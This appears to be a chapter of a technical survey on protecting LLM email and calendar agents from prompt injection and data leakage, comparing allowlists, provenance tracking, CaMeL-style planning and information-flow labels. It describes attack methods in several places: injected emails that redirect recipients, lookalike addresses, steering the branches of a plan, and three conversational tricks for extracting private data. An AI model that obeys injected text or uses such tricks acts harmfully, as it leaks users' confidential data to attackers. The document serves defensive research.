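A list of permitted recipients works only if the checker reads the fields that contain the addresses. Yin's original gate checked fields called `recipient`, `to`, `account`, `target` and `email`, but AgentDojo's email tool uses `recipients`, `cc` and `bcc`. The gate therefore never found an address, so its recipient check didn't apply to any email, and no error message revealed the gap. Yin later corrected the field list.

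In the travel tests, the gate with the longer field list still didn't check calendar events, because Yin had added the event tools without adding the names of their guest fields. Another version refused any high-risk call in which it couldn't find a recipient field. That stopped the attacks that used email and calendar tools, but it refused 967 calls in total and cut utility to 54.6%. Refusing such calls by default is reasonable only after someone has described the known tools properly.

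The same mistake appears in code that developers may copy. In its guide to prompt injection, Nylas tells developers to reject every unapproved address in the "to", "cc" and "bcc" fields, but its sample function checks only the "to" field. An agent built from that sample could send a hidden copy to anyone.

Software that sorts fields automatically doesn't fully solve this either. *CapLite* (2026) compared an automatically derived policy with a language model's labels for 79 arguments of tools that change something. The model labelled some arguments security-critical, meaning they need more protection than ordinary content, but the policy classed 17 of these as times or settings. Most were dates and times, but one was a share permission. The model's labels may also contain errors, so a person would need to examine these 17 disagreements.

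*ToolFence* (2026) describes a guard for agents that uses a human-reviewed manifest of each tool's arguments, with the sensitive ones marked. The model may read third-party descriptions, but the checker relies on the manifest. Someone still has to review the manifest whenever a tool changes.

A check at the mail platform can catch email recipients that a check on the agent's tool call misses. Nylas' outbound rules cover every recipient, including those in "bcc" and the SMTP envelope, which contains the addresses that mail servers use for delivery. The rules therefore work regardless of the field names in the agent's tool. They apply only to mail sent through Nylas, so calendar events need a separate check.

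A message to a team's mailing list reaches every member, and an outside contractor may be among them. Nylas warns of agents that reply to a whole distribution list because a prompt said "reply all". The checker could look up the list's members and test each one. If it can't look them up, it should require separate approval for the list, even when the company's domain is permitted.

The checker also can't control what happens after delivery. Ben can forward Maya's message, or his mailbox may forward it automatically. HexDocs' *GoogleApi.Calendar.V3.Model.Event* lists a calendar event setting called `guestsCanInviteOthers`, which is on by default, so Ben could add someone after the checker had approved the guest list. Turning it off prevents this. If the event has default visibility, people who can see the details on Ben's calendar may also be able to read the event there, even if Maya's own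 calendar is private. If the event includes a meeting room booking, anyone with access to the room's calendar may be able to read it too.

Even a complete and correct recipient list doesn't control what the message contains. *AgentRedBench* includes attacks where the reply goes to the right person but contains text the attacker supplied. Bouras and colleagues state that CapScope doesn't protect confidentiality, because an agent can read data with one permission and move it with another. Preventing that requires rules on which data may go to which recipient, the subject of a later section.

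### The cost of a strict list

Every list of known recipients will sometimes block a legitimate new one. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, measured this with a gateway that checks an agent's tool calls on a separate machine. The test used 20 pairs of user tasks and attacks from AgentDojo's banking setting, and the gateway allowed payments only to known payees. Utility without an attack fell from 100% to 80% on both models tested, Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash, because the gateway blocked one legitimate payment to a new payee.

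Neither model had completed any of the attacks without the gateway, so the list couldn't lower the attack success rate. It did block seven calls that served the attacker's goals, including two password changes. But the utility figure comes from a very small sample, only about five separate tasks if refusing one payment lowers utility by 20 percentage points. It also concerns payments, not mail, and the number of new people a mail assistant writes to depends heavily on its user's job.

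Yin's larger banking test showed a clearer benefit. Across 576 attacked runs per defence, a gate with a list of approved accounts reduced the attack success rate from 4.3% to 0.5%, while utility fell from 86.6% to 79.7%. The three attacks that succeeded despite the gate were all password changes, which have no recipient to check. The same gate made no significant difference in the workspace, travel and Slack settings. In the workspace setting, attacks almost never succeeded, at 0.31% without the gate and 0.42% with it.

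In the travel tests, the gate blocked 29 calls once Yin had added the missing field names. One was an attack. The other 28 were emails to the user's wife, which the gate blocked because nobody had put her on the list, even though the user had asked the agent to contact her. Utility was 72.0%, compared with 76.4% without a defence. These figures come from a single run with one model, DeepSeek-chat.

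Some of the lost utility comes from agents that give up after a refusal. In *Environment Steering*, Summers, Raghunath and colleagues (2026) return an explanation with each refusal, including which condition failed and where the agent can find an acceptable value. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with tasks such as online shopping, their agent completed more tasks than an undefended one and had an attack success rate of 0%. They prepared policies for the individual tasks in advance, some by hand, which a general assistant's developers couldn't do for every request. But the explanations would be easy to adopt. If the checker reported that Maya's team could read the event's description, her assistant could make the event private and try again.

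A list of known recipients makes no sense for some jobs. For sales tools that write to any prospective customer, Nylas advises developers to drop the list and rely on sending limits and human approval.

No fixed list of allowed recipients can handle one of Yin's banking tasks. The user asks the agent to pay rent to a new landlord, whose account number is the same one that the benchmark's attackers use. If the list includes the number, the injected payments go through, and if it doesn't, the user can't pay the rent. The checker therefore has to distinguish whether the number came from the user or from the attacker's text.

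## Keeping untrusted text from choosing the recipient

Suppose Maya's list of permitted recipients includes Dana, a contractor who sometimes works with her team. Maya asks her assistant to send Ben the public summary. While looking for the right thread, the assistant reads an email claiming that Dana has taken over the review and needs the full report. If the assistant sends Dana the report, the recipient check passes, because her address is genuine and on the list. But the email's author, not Maya, chose Dana as the recipient, and that author could be Dana or someone who has broken into her mailbox.

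To refuse this call, the checker needs argument provenance, a record of which source supplied the value of each tool-call argument. The same record would let the checker decide the case of the landlord's account number.

### Recording where an address came from

*Agent-Sentry* (2026) defines an argument's provenance as the set of tools whose output contributed to its value, plus the user's prompt if that contributed too. If the system can't trace a source, it labels the source unknown and treats it as hostile.

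Values often have more than one source, so the record needs a rule for combining them. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, describe a monitor called PACT that tags each value with its sources O and a trust level τ. When the agent combines values a and b, the result gets these tags:

`O = O(a) ∪ O(b)` and `τ = min(τ(a), τ(b))`

An address made from a name in Maya's request and a domain in the stranger's email would therefore be tagged with both sources and the trust level of the stranger's email. The tags also have to carry over from one step to the next. Otherwise the assistant could copy an address from an email into a note and read the note later, and the address would appear to come from a safe source. When Fan and colleagues turned off tracking between steps in a controlled test, the share of attacks PACT stopped fell from 100% to 80%.

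PACT checks each argument separately because the arguments in one call can legitimately come from different sources. If a user asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to her boss, the page has to determine the body of the email but must not determine the recipient. A single decision on the whole call would either block this task or let the page redirect the email. PACT gives each argument a role, such as target or content, and requires more trust for a target. The next section covers what private data the body may contain.

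In a harder version of the Dana case, the email mentions Dana without giving her address, so the assistant looks her up in Maya's contacts. The record would then show a trusted source for the address, even though an outsider chose the recipient. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, argues that the record must cover everything that may have influenced the choice of a value, as well as where its characters came from. His design also requires authority for the call itself, so an email can't trigger an extra message to a legitimate recipient. PACT's guarantee doesn't cover attacks in which the model makes a dangerous call using only trusted values.

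However, it is hard to record which choices the stranger's email influenced. Once a model has read the email, any later choice might have been affected, so a cautious system would have to treat all of those choices as untrusted. One way to avoid this is to make the choices before the model reads anything.

### Fixing the plan in advance

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe this approach for an assistant that manages a user's email and calendar. The assistant writes its plan before it reads any mail, so the email about Dana can't add a step that sends her a message.

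The plan can fix a recipient only if the user's request identifies one. In one example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a user asks the assistant to tell her regular collaborators that she will be on vacation. The assistant has to work out who they are, for instance from how often they appear in recent emails and meetings, so the plan must leave the addresses blank. As the researchers acknowledge, untrusted data can still influence who receives the message. An outsider who sent enough emails and invitations might count as a regular collaborator.

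Another design divides the work between two models. A privileged model writes the plan and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. When the quarantined model finds an address, ordinary software stores it under a name such as `$VAR$`, and the privileged model can put that name in a tool call without seeing the address. Hostile text therefore can't give the privileged model instructions. It can still make the quarantined model return an attacker's address instead of the intended recipient's, and the software would then insert that address into the call.

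A Google DeepMind paper, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), addresses this weakness with a system called CaMeL. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works. He had proposed the two-model design in 2023, and CaMeL adds an interpreter, a program that runs the plan line by line and tracks where each value came from. If Maya said that Ben's address was in the notes of their last meeting, the planning model might write this program:

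```
notes   = find_file("notes of the last meeting")
address = reading_model("Find Ben's email address", notes,
                        returns=EmailAddress)
summary = find_file("public summary")
send_message(to=address, attachments=[summary])
```

The interpreter marks `notes` as text that other people may have written. It marks `address` the same way, because the reading model derived it from `notes`. Before running `send_message`, the interpreter applies that tool's rule. In Willison's example, the rule allows the message if the recipient is a known, trusted address. Otherwise, the system can ask the user. If someone had planted the stranger's address in the notes, the interpreter would stop before sending the message.

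How much this protects Maya depends on the rule. If someone had replaced Ben's address in the notes with Dana's, a rule that accepts any trusted address would still let the message through. CaMeL can enforce stricter rules. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which checks CaMeL-style plans before they run, reproduces one that refuses a password change unless the new password comes from the user. A similar rule for recipients would stop the report from going to Dana, but it would also block the message to Ben, because his address comes from the notes. Users also have to write and maintain these rules, which CaMeL's developers list among its limitations.

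Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that untrusted data can't add new branches to a CaMeL plan but can affect which existing branch runs. If the plan sends the summary to Dana when an email says Ben is away, and to Ben otherwise, an attacker who writes that email can choose who receives the summary. Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that provenance can disappear when one CaMeL agent puts untrusted text into its instructions to another.

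### What CaMeL costs

Researchers who have rerun CaMeL on AgentDojo agree that it stops attacks well, but they differ on how much it reduces utility. *SecureClaw* (2026) adapted the released code and recorded no successful attacks in 629 attacked runs. When there was no attack, CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 user tasks. *AgentSys* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly weak model, and found that CaMeL reduced the attack success rate from 30.66% to zero and utility from 63.54% to 29.97%. But Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Aligning Provenance with Authorization*, reported 48% utility for CaMeL with the same model. This gap suggests that CaMeL's utility depends heavily on how researchers adapt and configure it.

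Some tasks fail for reasons unrelated to security rules. *CaMeLoT* reports that 22 of the 97 tasks failed under both CaMeL and its own system because the generated plan didn't do what the user wanted. A model that must plan before seeing the data can't adjust when a file is missing or a search returns something unexpected. Better planning models should reduce these failures.

The rules can also keep the agent from completing legitimate tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) tested CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with CaMeL's policy checks on and off. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked the attack in every run that finished, but it completed only 18 of 48 attack-free runs, about half as many as without them. With the checks off, a few attacks succeeded. In two of the successful attacks, the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely.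 The planning model wrote a program that would carry out whatever tool calls the file specified, so the attacker's instructions ran as part of the approved plan.

### Giving each argument an owner

The planning model doesn't have to be kept away from untrusted text if a checker controls which source may fill each argument. Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, do this in a system called IntentCap. It sorts everything the agent reads into four kinds of source, and each may supply only certain parts of a permission:

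- The user's request supplies the goal, the selected files, the permitted destinations and any approvals.
- Workflow instructions, such as a company procedure, supply the steps.
- Tool descriptions supply the functions that the agent can call and the credentials they may use.
- The runtime environment, which includes tool results and file contents, supplies observed values.

In one example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and create one issue (a task entry) in a named GitHub repository. One PDF contains hidden instructions to use the attacker's repository instead. Before the agent can create the issue, a language model drafts a short-lived permission and points to the words in the user's request that support the destination. Ordinary code then looks for those words in the request. It finds them for the repository the user named and allows the call, but it finds none for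 the attacker's repository and refuses. The PDFs can still supply text for the body of the issue.

Under this rule, the checker would refuse a message to Dana whether her address came from the email or from Maya's own contacts, because Maya's request names Ben and contains nothing that supports sending to Dana. The rule also catches the agent's own mistakes. Zheng and colleagues describe an agent that misreads a table heading in a PDF as the name of the repository, and the checker would reject that name for the same reason.

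The check needs a definite recipient to compare against. IntentCap takes permitted destinations from structured parts of the user's message, such as a named repository or a selected file. Maya only typed "Ben", so her mail program would probably have to let her pick him from a menu and store his address with the request. Otherwise the check could reject legitimate recipients, as Yin's word-for-word gate did. Pasted text is also a problem, because if Maya copies an email into her request, an outsider's words become part of her message. IntentCap's prototype doesn't let text of uncertain origin fill fields such as the destination.

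Zheng and colleagues tested the checker on events from four existing benchmarks, including AgentDojo. It wrongly accepted none of 3,746 security-sensitive events, and it allowed all 3,813 legitimate actions in a separate set. When they merged the four kinds of source into one trusted category, the checker wrongly accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have refused, or 94%. When they merged just two kinds, it wrongly accepted between 43% and 50%, depending on the pair.

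These results show that the checker's decisions depend on keeping the sources apart, so a wrong source label could do serious damage. But the researchers only replayed prepared events to the checker, with no live agent deciding what to do after a refusal. They left end-to-end attack success and adaptive attacks for later work. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and tries to corrupt the labels or the drafted permissions. The zero therefore isn't an attack success rate and shouldn't be compared with CaMeL's.

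Fan and colleagues did test PACT, which also applies a rule to each argument, with live agents on AgentDojo. On the three models they call strongest, PACT stopped every attack and completed 38.1% to 46.4% of tasks. CaMeL also stopped every attack but completed only 28.9% to 30.9%, while undefended agents completed 46.4% to 59.8%. Checking each argument thus avoided some of CaMeL's loss in task completion. The security result is less informative because the undefended agents already resisted at least 24 of the 27 attack goals.

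PACT also had to infer the source of each value while the agent was running, first by looking for exact matches and then by using a language model for unclear cases. On 20 real tools, it identified the source correctly only 77.4% of the time. Unclear cases default to a less trusted label, so many errors only block legitimate work, but giving a value too trusted a label could let an outsider's address through. CaMeL doesn't need to infer sources, because its interpreter runs every step that produces a value. However, Garby and colleagues found program structures in which it fails to mark a value that depends on sensitive data.

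### When only untrusted text contains the recipient

Some requests leave the choice of recipient to text that other people wrote. If Maya asks her assistant to "reply to whoever wrote about the invoice", the address is in an email from someone else. If she asks it to "invite everyone named in this document", the names are in a file that others may have edited. A rule that only her own words can fill the recipient field would block both requests. Without a rule, a stranger could get a reply just by writing to her about an invoice.

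The least disruptive option is to have a separate model extract the recipient from the text. It may return only an email address or a list of them, and ordinary code rejects anything else. Santos-Grueiro adds that trusted code should validate the result and release it for one named field, so an address released for "to" can't also fill "bcc" or count as an approval.

Extraction keeps instructions out of the planning model, but it doesn't control which address comes back. In *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) wrote 78 tasks that target this weakness. In each one, the attacker replaces a value the task needs with another of the same type, such as a different software package or an email address that closely resembles a colleague's. A lookalike address passes any format check because it is a valid address. They also gave ten of their harder tasks, drawn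 from several sets, to two current Claude models with the default safeguards on. Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack, but two succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, which both times sent a sales report to someone impersonating a colleague.

A directory lookup would catch the lookalike. Seip and colleagues built an agent, SA-CUA, that operates a computer through its screen and checks each extracted recipient against the user's contact book. One component works out the expected address from trusted sources, without seeing the extracted one, and ordinary code then compares the two. Because the text that supplied the extracted address can't influence this check, an attacker can make the comparison fail but can't make it accept an address of their choice. This assumes that the user has set up the contact book carefully and that nobody has tampered with it.

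On the 78 tasks, attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent 38.5% of the time with one model and 43.6% with another, counting an attack as successful if it worked in any run of the task. None succeeded against SA-CUA, which completed about as many tasks as the unprotected agent. On a benchmark of ordinary web tasks without attacks, SA-CUA completed about 50%, compared with 91% for the unprotected agent. Seip and colleagues attribute part of this gap to tasks that require acting on information the agent can't independently verify. An example would be a first invoice from a new supplier who isn't in Maya's contacts yet.

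A lookup also protects less when the names come from the document. The assistant can find each named person in the company directory, so the document can't supply outside addresses. But anyone who can edit the document can add a colleague's name, and the lookup will succeed. AuthGraph, a system by Wang and colleagues, is a partial remedy. Before the agent reads anything, a planner that sees only the user's request and the list of tools decides which tool's output may supply each important argument. In their example, a flight code must appear in the flight search results, so the agent can't book one planted in a hotel listing. For Maya, the guests' names would have to appear in the document, and an email couldn't add any.

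On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, AuthGraph reduced the attack success rate from 40% to 1%, and the agent completed 76% of its tasks. Wang and colleagues exclude attacks in which someone has altered the authoritative source, which here would be the document.

The remaining option is to show Maya the address, or the whole guest list, and ask her to approve it. This can handle new suppliers and outside guests, but the assistant has to wait for her, and she may overlook a lookalike address. The section on drafts and user approval covers how well people make such checks. The table compares the options for Maya's two requests.

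| What the assistant finds | Extraction only | Extraction and lookup | Question to Maya |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invoice email from a supplier in her contacts | Replies | Replies | Replies if she approves |
| An invoice email from a genuine new supplier | Replies | Refuses | Replies if she approves |
| An invoice email from a lookalike address | Replies to the attacker | Refuses | Depends on whether she notices |
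| A document naming three colleagues | Invites them if it contains their addresses | Invites them | Invites them if she approves |
| The same document with a colleague added by an attacker | Invites the extra person if it contains the address | Invites the extra person | Depends on whether she notices |

A sensible assistant could combine these by using the lookup first and asking Maya only when the lookup fails. It would then ask her about new suppliers and lookalikes, but not about people she already knows. The added colleague would still get an invitation without the assistant asking Maya, so she needs to approve the full list of invitees for any event with confidential details.

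None of this helps if the user tells the agent to do whatever someone else's text says. Garby and colleagues built an agent that can mark an untrusted value as trusted when a task requires it. Attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs on the banking tasks. Both times, the user had asked the agent to make a payment according to the instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. CaMeL's developers reported a successful attack on the same task and said their system is not meant to prevent it. The provenance record did not help because the user had told the agent to use that file.

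*ARGUS* (2026) tries to handle such tasks by checking whether each action that changes something has a complete chain of harmless causes behind it. Seip and colleagues instead use a classifier to check the user's request before the task starts. If the request doesn't describe the needed values well enough to verify them later, the agent asks the user to be more specific. Maya would only need to name the supplier who sent the invoice.

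## Rules on which data may go to which recipient

A recipient rule and a provenance rule would both let Maya's assistant send Ben the full report, because he is on every list of recipients it might use and Maya named him herself. To stop that, the checker needs information about who may read each piece of data. An information-flow label can provide this. Software attaches the label to data, and to anything derived from that data, to show how secret or trusted it is or who may read it.

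The technique is much older than language models. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) cites work from 1976 and describes the most common labels, which sort data into public or secret and into trusted or untrusted. Maya's report is secret from Ben but not from her finance director, so two levels of secrecy aren't enough, and her assistant needs labels that list who may see the report.

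### Labelling data with its readers

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe such labels as part of FIDES, an agent they built at Microsoft. The method has three steps:

1. When a tool reads something, software labels it with the set of people who may read it. For an email, Costa and colleagues use the sender and the recipients.
2. When the agent combines several pieces of data, the result takes the strictest label, which keeps only the readers that all the pieces have in common.
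3. Before a message goes out, the checker compares its recipients with the readers of the data in it, and refuses the call if any recipient is missing from that set.

In symbols, for data a and b and a call x that would disclose data d:

`Readers(a combined with b) = Readers(a) ∩ Readers(b)`

`allow x only if Reached(x) ⊆ Readers(d)`

Reached(x) is again everyone who could see the result of the call.

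Suppose anyone may read the public summary, but only Maya and Tom, the finance director, may read the full report. The assistant writes to Ben with the summary and, to be helpful, adds one figure from the report. The message then has these readers:

`Everyone ∩ {Maya, Tom} = {Maya, Tom}`

Ben isn't in the set, so the checker refuses the call. Including a single figure from the report has the same effect as including all of it, because the rule doesn't depend on how much of the report the message contains. If the assistant removes the figure, anyone may read the message, including Ben.

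| Contents of the message | Who may read it | To Ben | To Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Everyone | Allowed | Allowed |
| Public summary and one figure from the report | Maya, Tom | Refused | Refused only if others are copied in |
| Text from an email Ben sent Maya | Maya, Ben | Allowed | Refused |
| Text from Ben's email and one figure from the report | Maya | Refused | Refused |

Reader sets can shrink quickly when a message combines data. In the last row, Ben and Tom may each read part of the message, but neither may read all of it.

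The rule also keeps the report from the stranger, even if a mistake elsewhere has put his address on the list of permitted recipients. His email could still trigger a call that sends him the public summary, because, as Costa and colleagues point out, a rule on readers only limits what an injection can disclose. FIDES therefore has a second rule, which allows a call with serious consequences only if no untrusted data influenced it.

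### Data the model has already read

An attached file keeps its own label, but the body of a message is harder to label because the model writes it and may paraphrase anything it has read. Software can't reliably trace which sources affected which sentence. The cautious solution is for all text the model writes to carry the combined label of everything in its context.

This would severely limit a mail assistant. Only Maya and the stranger are permitted to read the stranger's email. Once the assistant has read it, nobody else would be permitted to read even a message containing only "See you on Thursday", so the checker would refuse to send that message to Ben.

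FIDES reduces the problem by keeping restricted data out of the model's context. When a tool returns data that would tighten the context's label, the software replaces it with a variable name, as in the two-model design described earlier, and the hidden data keeps its original label. Unlike CaMeL's planning model, a FIDES agent reads any data that wouldn't tighten the label and can revise its plan after each step.

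Sometimes the model can't continue without knowing something about the hidden data, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. It can then ask a quarantined model, and the software can require an answer of a fixed type, such as yes or no. FIDES adds the type to the label because a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, while free text could contain the whole report. A policy can then accept yes-or-no answers and refuse free text. But even one bit can disclose too much, since whether the company made a loss may be the most sensitive fact in the report.

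Recipients can also learn things from which actions an agent takes. Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES can enforce explicit secrecy, which covers data that flows directly into a call but not data that affects which calls the agent makes. Suppose Maya's assistant books an urgent meeting with Ben only if the report shows a loss. The invitation reveals the loss even though it contains no text from the report. Preventing such leaks completely would require forbidding almost every outward call after the agent had read anything confidential, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive. The section on call limits covers a related leak, through permitted fields such as event times.

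### Trusted release

Combining data can only remove readers, but some tasks need to add them. Maya may want Ben to have three harmless facts from the confidential report, for example. A trusted release, also called declassification, is a fixed step that selects approved fields and gives the result a less restrictive label. For the report it could look like this:

```
release_to_ben(report):
    result = {
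        title:             report.title,
        period:            report.period,
        published_revenue: report.published_revenue
    }
    refuse if any field has an unexpected format
    set the readers of result to {Maya, Tom, Ben}
    return result
```

The assistant may run this step, but it can't choose the fields or the readers. Someone with authority over the report has to approve both in advance.

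A mistake in this code would defeat the system of labels. If the programmer had typed `forecast_revenue` by accident, the code would label the confidential forecast as suitable for Ben. The checker would then find Ben's name on the label and allow the message. Later checks wouldn't catch the error, because they all rely on the same label. The format check helps only a little, since a forecast and a published figure are both numbers.

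*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) includes a task that needs a release of this kind. The user asks an agent to find a new employee's onboarding buddy in a confidential personnel file and email the name to the onboarding team, without any other personal information. A redaction step has to separate the name from the rest of the file. The APPA system treats such steps as trusted components, and its security proofs assume they work correctly.

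Software could also treat a user's own instruction as permission to release data. Costa and colleagues note that if no untrusted text has influenced a call, a breach of the reader rule "can be assumed to be intentional". This would let Maya tell her assistant to send Ben one confidential figure. But the assumption is weak for language models, which can overshare without an attacker. Both DeepSeek models did so in Dong and colleagues' test when a form had blank fields. Maya should have to approve the exact figure before it goes out, because the assistant might have added it without being asked.

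### What labels cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. By their count, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent with no rules. With FIDES' method of hiding data, 21 succeeded with the rules off and none with the rules on. AgentDojo's automatic scoring still recorded three successes with the rules on, but the researchers inspected these and judged them to be false.

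The rules cut the share of tasks the basic agent completed from about 84% to 42%, averaged over AgentDojo's four settings. FIDES completed about 50% with the same rules. Its advantage over the basic agent grew from 8 percentage points with GPT-4o to 16 with o1, a stronger reasoning model at the time. Some of FIDES' failures happened because the model confused variable names, which newer models should do less often.

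Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, also report a large loss of utility. Their system writes a complete plan before running any tool, works out the labels for every step, and rejects the plan if any step would break a rule. With label checks on, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 0.0% of the time, but utility fell from 53.0% to 29.0%. On a version of the benchmark where tasks build on earlier requests, attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time and utility fell from 62.5% to 35.3%.

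SPA is stricter than FIDES when a plan has a branch that depends on confidential data, because every step in that branch inherits the restriction. The urgent meeting that reveals a loss would therefore fail the check. SPA's planning model also writes only one plan per request. If the checker rejects that plan, the request fails without the model trying a safer one.

These figures provide little evidence of how much reader sets reduce task completion. Girrens and Wang attribute SPA's loss mainly to its rules on trust, which reject plans that pass untrusted data to sensitive actions. In the FIDES experiment, the software hid data only because it was untrusted, never because it was confidential. The travel tasks offer the best hint, because many of their tools could run in an untrusted context as long as no data went to the wrong reader, and no data did. The basic agent completed 73% of these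 tasks with the rules on and 70% with them off, so the rules did not lower its completion rate. However, a travel benchmark contains few secrets that a legitimate task has to work around. The rule would restrict an assistant that handles personnel files much more often.

Labels can also protect data that an agent keeps between tasks. SPA stores each result together with its label, so a figure that the assistant saves on Monday has the same restrictions on Tuesday. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) surveyed methods for governing what agents do with data and found that only information-flow control covered both leaks from combining data and leaks that build up over several sessions.

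### Helping a blocked agent recover

Reading more data can't add anyone to the set of permitted readers. Kravchenko and colleagues prove this for APPA, which intersects reader sets in the same way as FIDES, so each new piece of data either leaves the set unchanged or makes it smaller. If Ben isn't in the set now, the assistant can't get permission to send to him by reading more. Without another way forward, it may keep retrying a call that the checker will always refuse.

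APPA therefore returns a list of possible remedies with each refusal. If the assistant has tried to send Ben a message containing the confidential figure, it might have two options:

- **Use a trusted release.** An approved step produces a version that Ben may read, for instance by removing the figure.
- **Ask for an exception.** A person, a fixed rule or a separate model with the necessary authority approves this exact call. The label stays the same, so sending the figure again would require another approval.

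The assistant can also avoid the problem by starting a temporary branch before it opens the report. The branch is a copy of the conversation that reads the report separately and returns only an answer in a format chosen beforehand. The format can allow yes or no, a number within a range, or an item from a fixed list, but no free text. If the answer's label allows Ben to read it, the assistant can still write to him from the main conversation. The format alone doesn't make the answer true or safe to share. A misled branch can return a false answer that fits the format, and a system that lets more people read the answer is relying on a trusted release.

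APPA checks a call against the label that the data would have after the call. This matters for tools that read and send in a single call. One of the test tools reads a confidential finance document and emails it to an outside lawyer. A check based only on what the agent had already read would allow this call, because none of that data was confidential. APPA includes the document's label in the check and refuses the call before the tool opens the document.

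Kravchenko and colleagues wrote 20 office tasks to test the system. In one, the user asks the agent to combine project codes from a personnel document and a finance document, email the result to the chief financial officer, and copy in the controller. The chief financial officer may read both documents, but the controller may not. A correct agent sends the result only to the chief financial officer, even though the user asked it to copy in the controller.

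Across three current models, APPA completed 88% to 90% of runs, and no attacks succeeded in 600 runs. Versions without the protections completed 90% to 92.5%, with attack success rates between 30% and 39.5%. Removing the suggested remedies from the agent running GPT-5.6 Luna cut utility from 88% to 35%, and removing the branches instead cut it to 56.5%. No attacks succeeded in either case.

These results are encouraging, but Kravchenko and colleagues designed the tasks to exercise APPA's own features. They also compared APPA with two versions of FIDES, which completed 36% to 46% of runs and let through many attacks. Their rules for those versions omitted some restrictions that the tasks required, such as exact recipients, so the comparison doesn't show that FIDES itself is that weak.

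### Judging whether a disclosure is appropriate

A reader set can show that Tom may read Maya's medical certificate, but not whether the assistant should send it to him today. He may need it to arrange her sick leave, but he shouldn't see it during a pay review. Contextual integrity is a theory of privacy that accounts for such differences. As Lahjouji and Colaco explain, it judges a disclosure by whether it suits the context and the roles of the people involved, so a disclosure can be wrong even if the information isn't secret.

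Wang and Zhang (2026), in *AgentPrivArena*, describe each disclosure by five attributes. In the medical example they would be:

- **Sender:** Maya, through her assistant
- **Recipient:** Tom
- **Subject:** Maya, because the information is about her
- **Type of information:** a health record
- **Conditions of sharing:** only to arrange sick leave

The last attribute overlaps with purpose limitation, which the next section covers. A developer could write fixed rules for all five attributes, but would have to anticipate every combination that matters. Several systems use a language model because it can evaluate cases that nobody anticipated.

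An early example is AirGapAgent, which Bagdasarian and colleagues proposed in 2024. Wang and Zhang describe it as withholding data from the agent so that the agent can't disclose it. Their own system, AgentPrivAudit, lets the agent read everything and intervenes before the agent writes. In one stage, a model lists the possible disclosures from what the agent has read, with the five attributes for each. In another stage, before any outbound message, the model decides whether to allow each disclosure, replace its details with something more general, or block it.

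Wang and Zhang tested five models on 389 tasks with working email, calendar and chat services. They counted a task as a leak if at least two of three judging models classified the agent's final action as disclosing a protected item. They also tested the auditor with three different questions about each disclosure.

| Protection | Tasks with a leak | Helpfulness (0 to 3) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 2.60 |
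| A general privacy instruction to the agent | 43.0% | 2.64 |
| Auditor asks whether the data identifies someone else | 26.5% | 2.55 |
| Auditor asks whether the task needs the data | 19.7% | 2.59 |
| Auditor asks whether the disclosure suits the context | 17.8% | 2.59 |

Asking the contextual question gave the lowest leak rate for all five models, though it was only slightly better than asking what the task needed. It hardly changed helpfulness, whereas the label checks in FIDES and SPA blocked a large share of legitimate work. Even with the question, more than one task in six leaked data, which would be a poor record for an assistant that sends dozens of messages a day.

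The tasks also came from PrivacyLens, an older collection that mainly tests whether agents overshare during ordinary work. An attacker can try to influence the model that makes the judgement. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, developed three attacks that do this through ordinary requests, with no injected instructions:

- The attacker invites the agent to fill in its part of a shared document, so that the disclosure looks like teamwork.
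- The attacker asks the agent to clean up a list that mixes real and invented private facts. The entries it refuses to delete reveal which ones are real.
- The attacker asks for the information through one channel and gets the agent to disclose it through another, so that the agent doesn't connect the two.

Researchers tested new attacks on an agent whose instructions included a detailed privacy procedure. The procedure required the agent to check who was asking, contact the person the data was about, and wait for consent. Earlier attacks had extracted 1.9% to 3.0% of the private items, but the new ones extracted 43.8% to 75.6%. The procedure began when someone requested information, and the model often didn't recognise that anyone had, so it didn't reach the later steps.

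Shim and colleagues' own defence, FlowSeal, takes that decision away from the model. It labels private records with their owners, based on where the records came from. Ordinary software then inspects every call that writes or shares something, and the model can't skip this inspection. FlowSeal reduced leakage from the shared-document attack from 52.2% to 0.5%, and across all eight attacks tested, between 0% and 3.3% of the private items leaked. It completed 72.4% of legitimate tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the other defences. In a test with live Gmail and Notion accounts, leakage from the list-cleaning attack was 34.7% under another model-based checker and zero under FlowSeal.

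FlowSeal still uses a language model to decide whether a proposed message reveals a protected record, since a paraphrase may share no words with the original. The model receives only the records and the proposed message, so the attacker can't influence it through the conversation, but it can miss a disclosure. Shim and colleagues exclude prompt injection from their tests, so the results don't show how FlowSeal would handle the stranger's email to Maya.

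Leak rates from the two studies aren't comparable, because one counts tasks and the other counts items. Still, the attacks are a strong reason not to let a model decide whether to run a check. For Maya, fixed software should inspect every message and enforce the reader sets. A model could then look for disclosures that the reader sets allow but that are inappropriate in context, as long as the model can only add restrictions.

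### Relevance isn't permission

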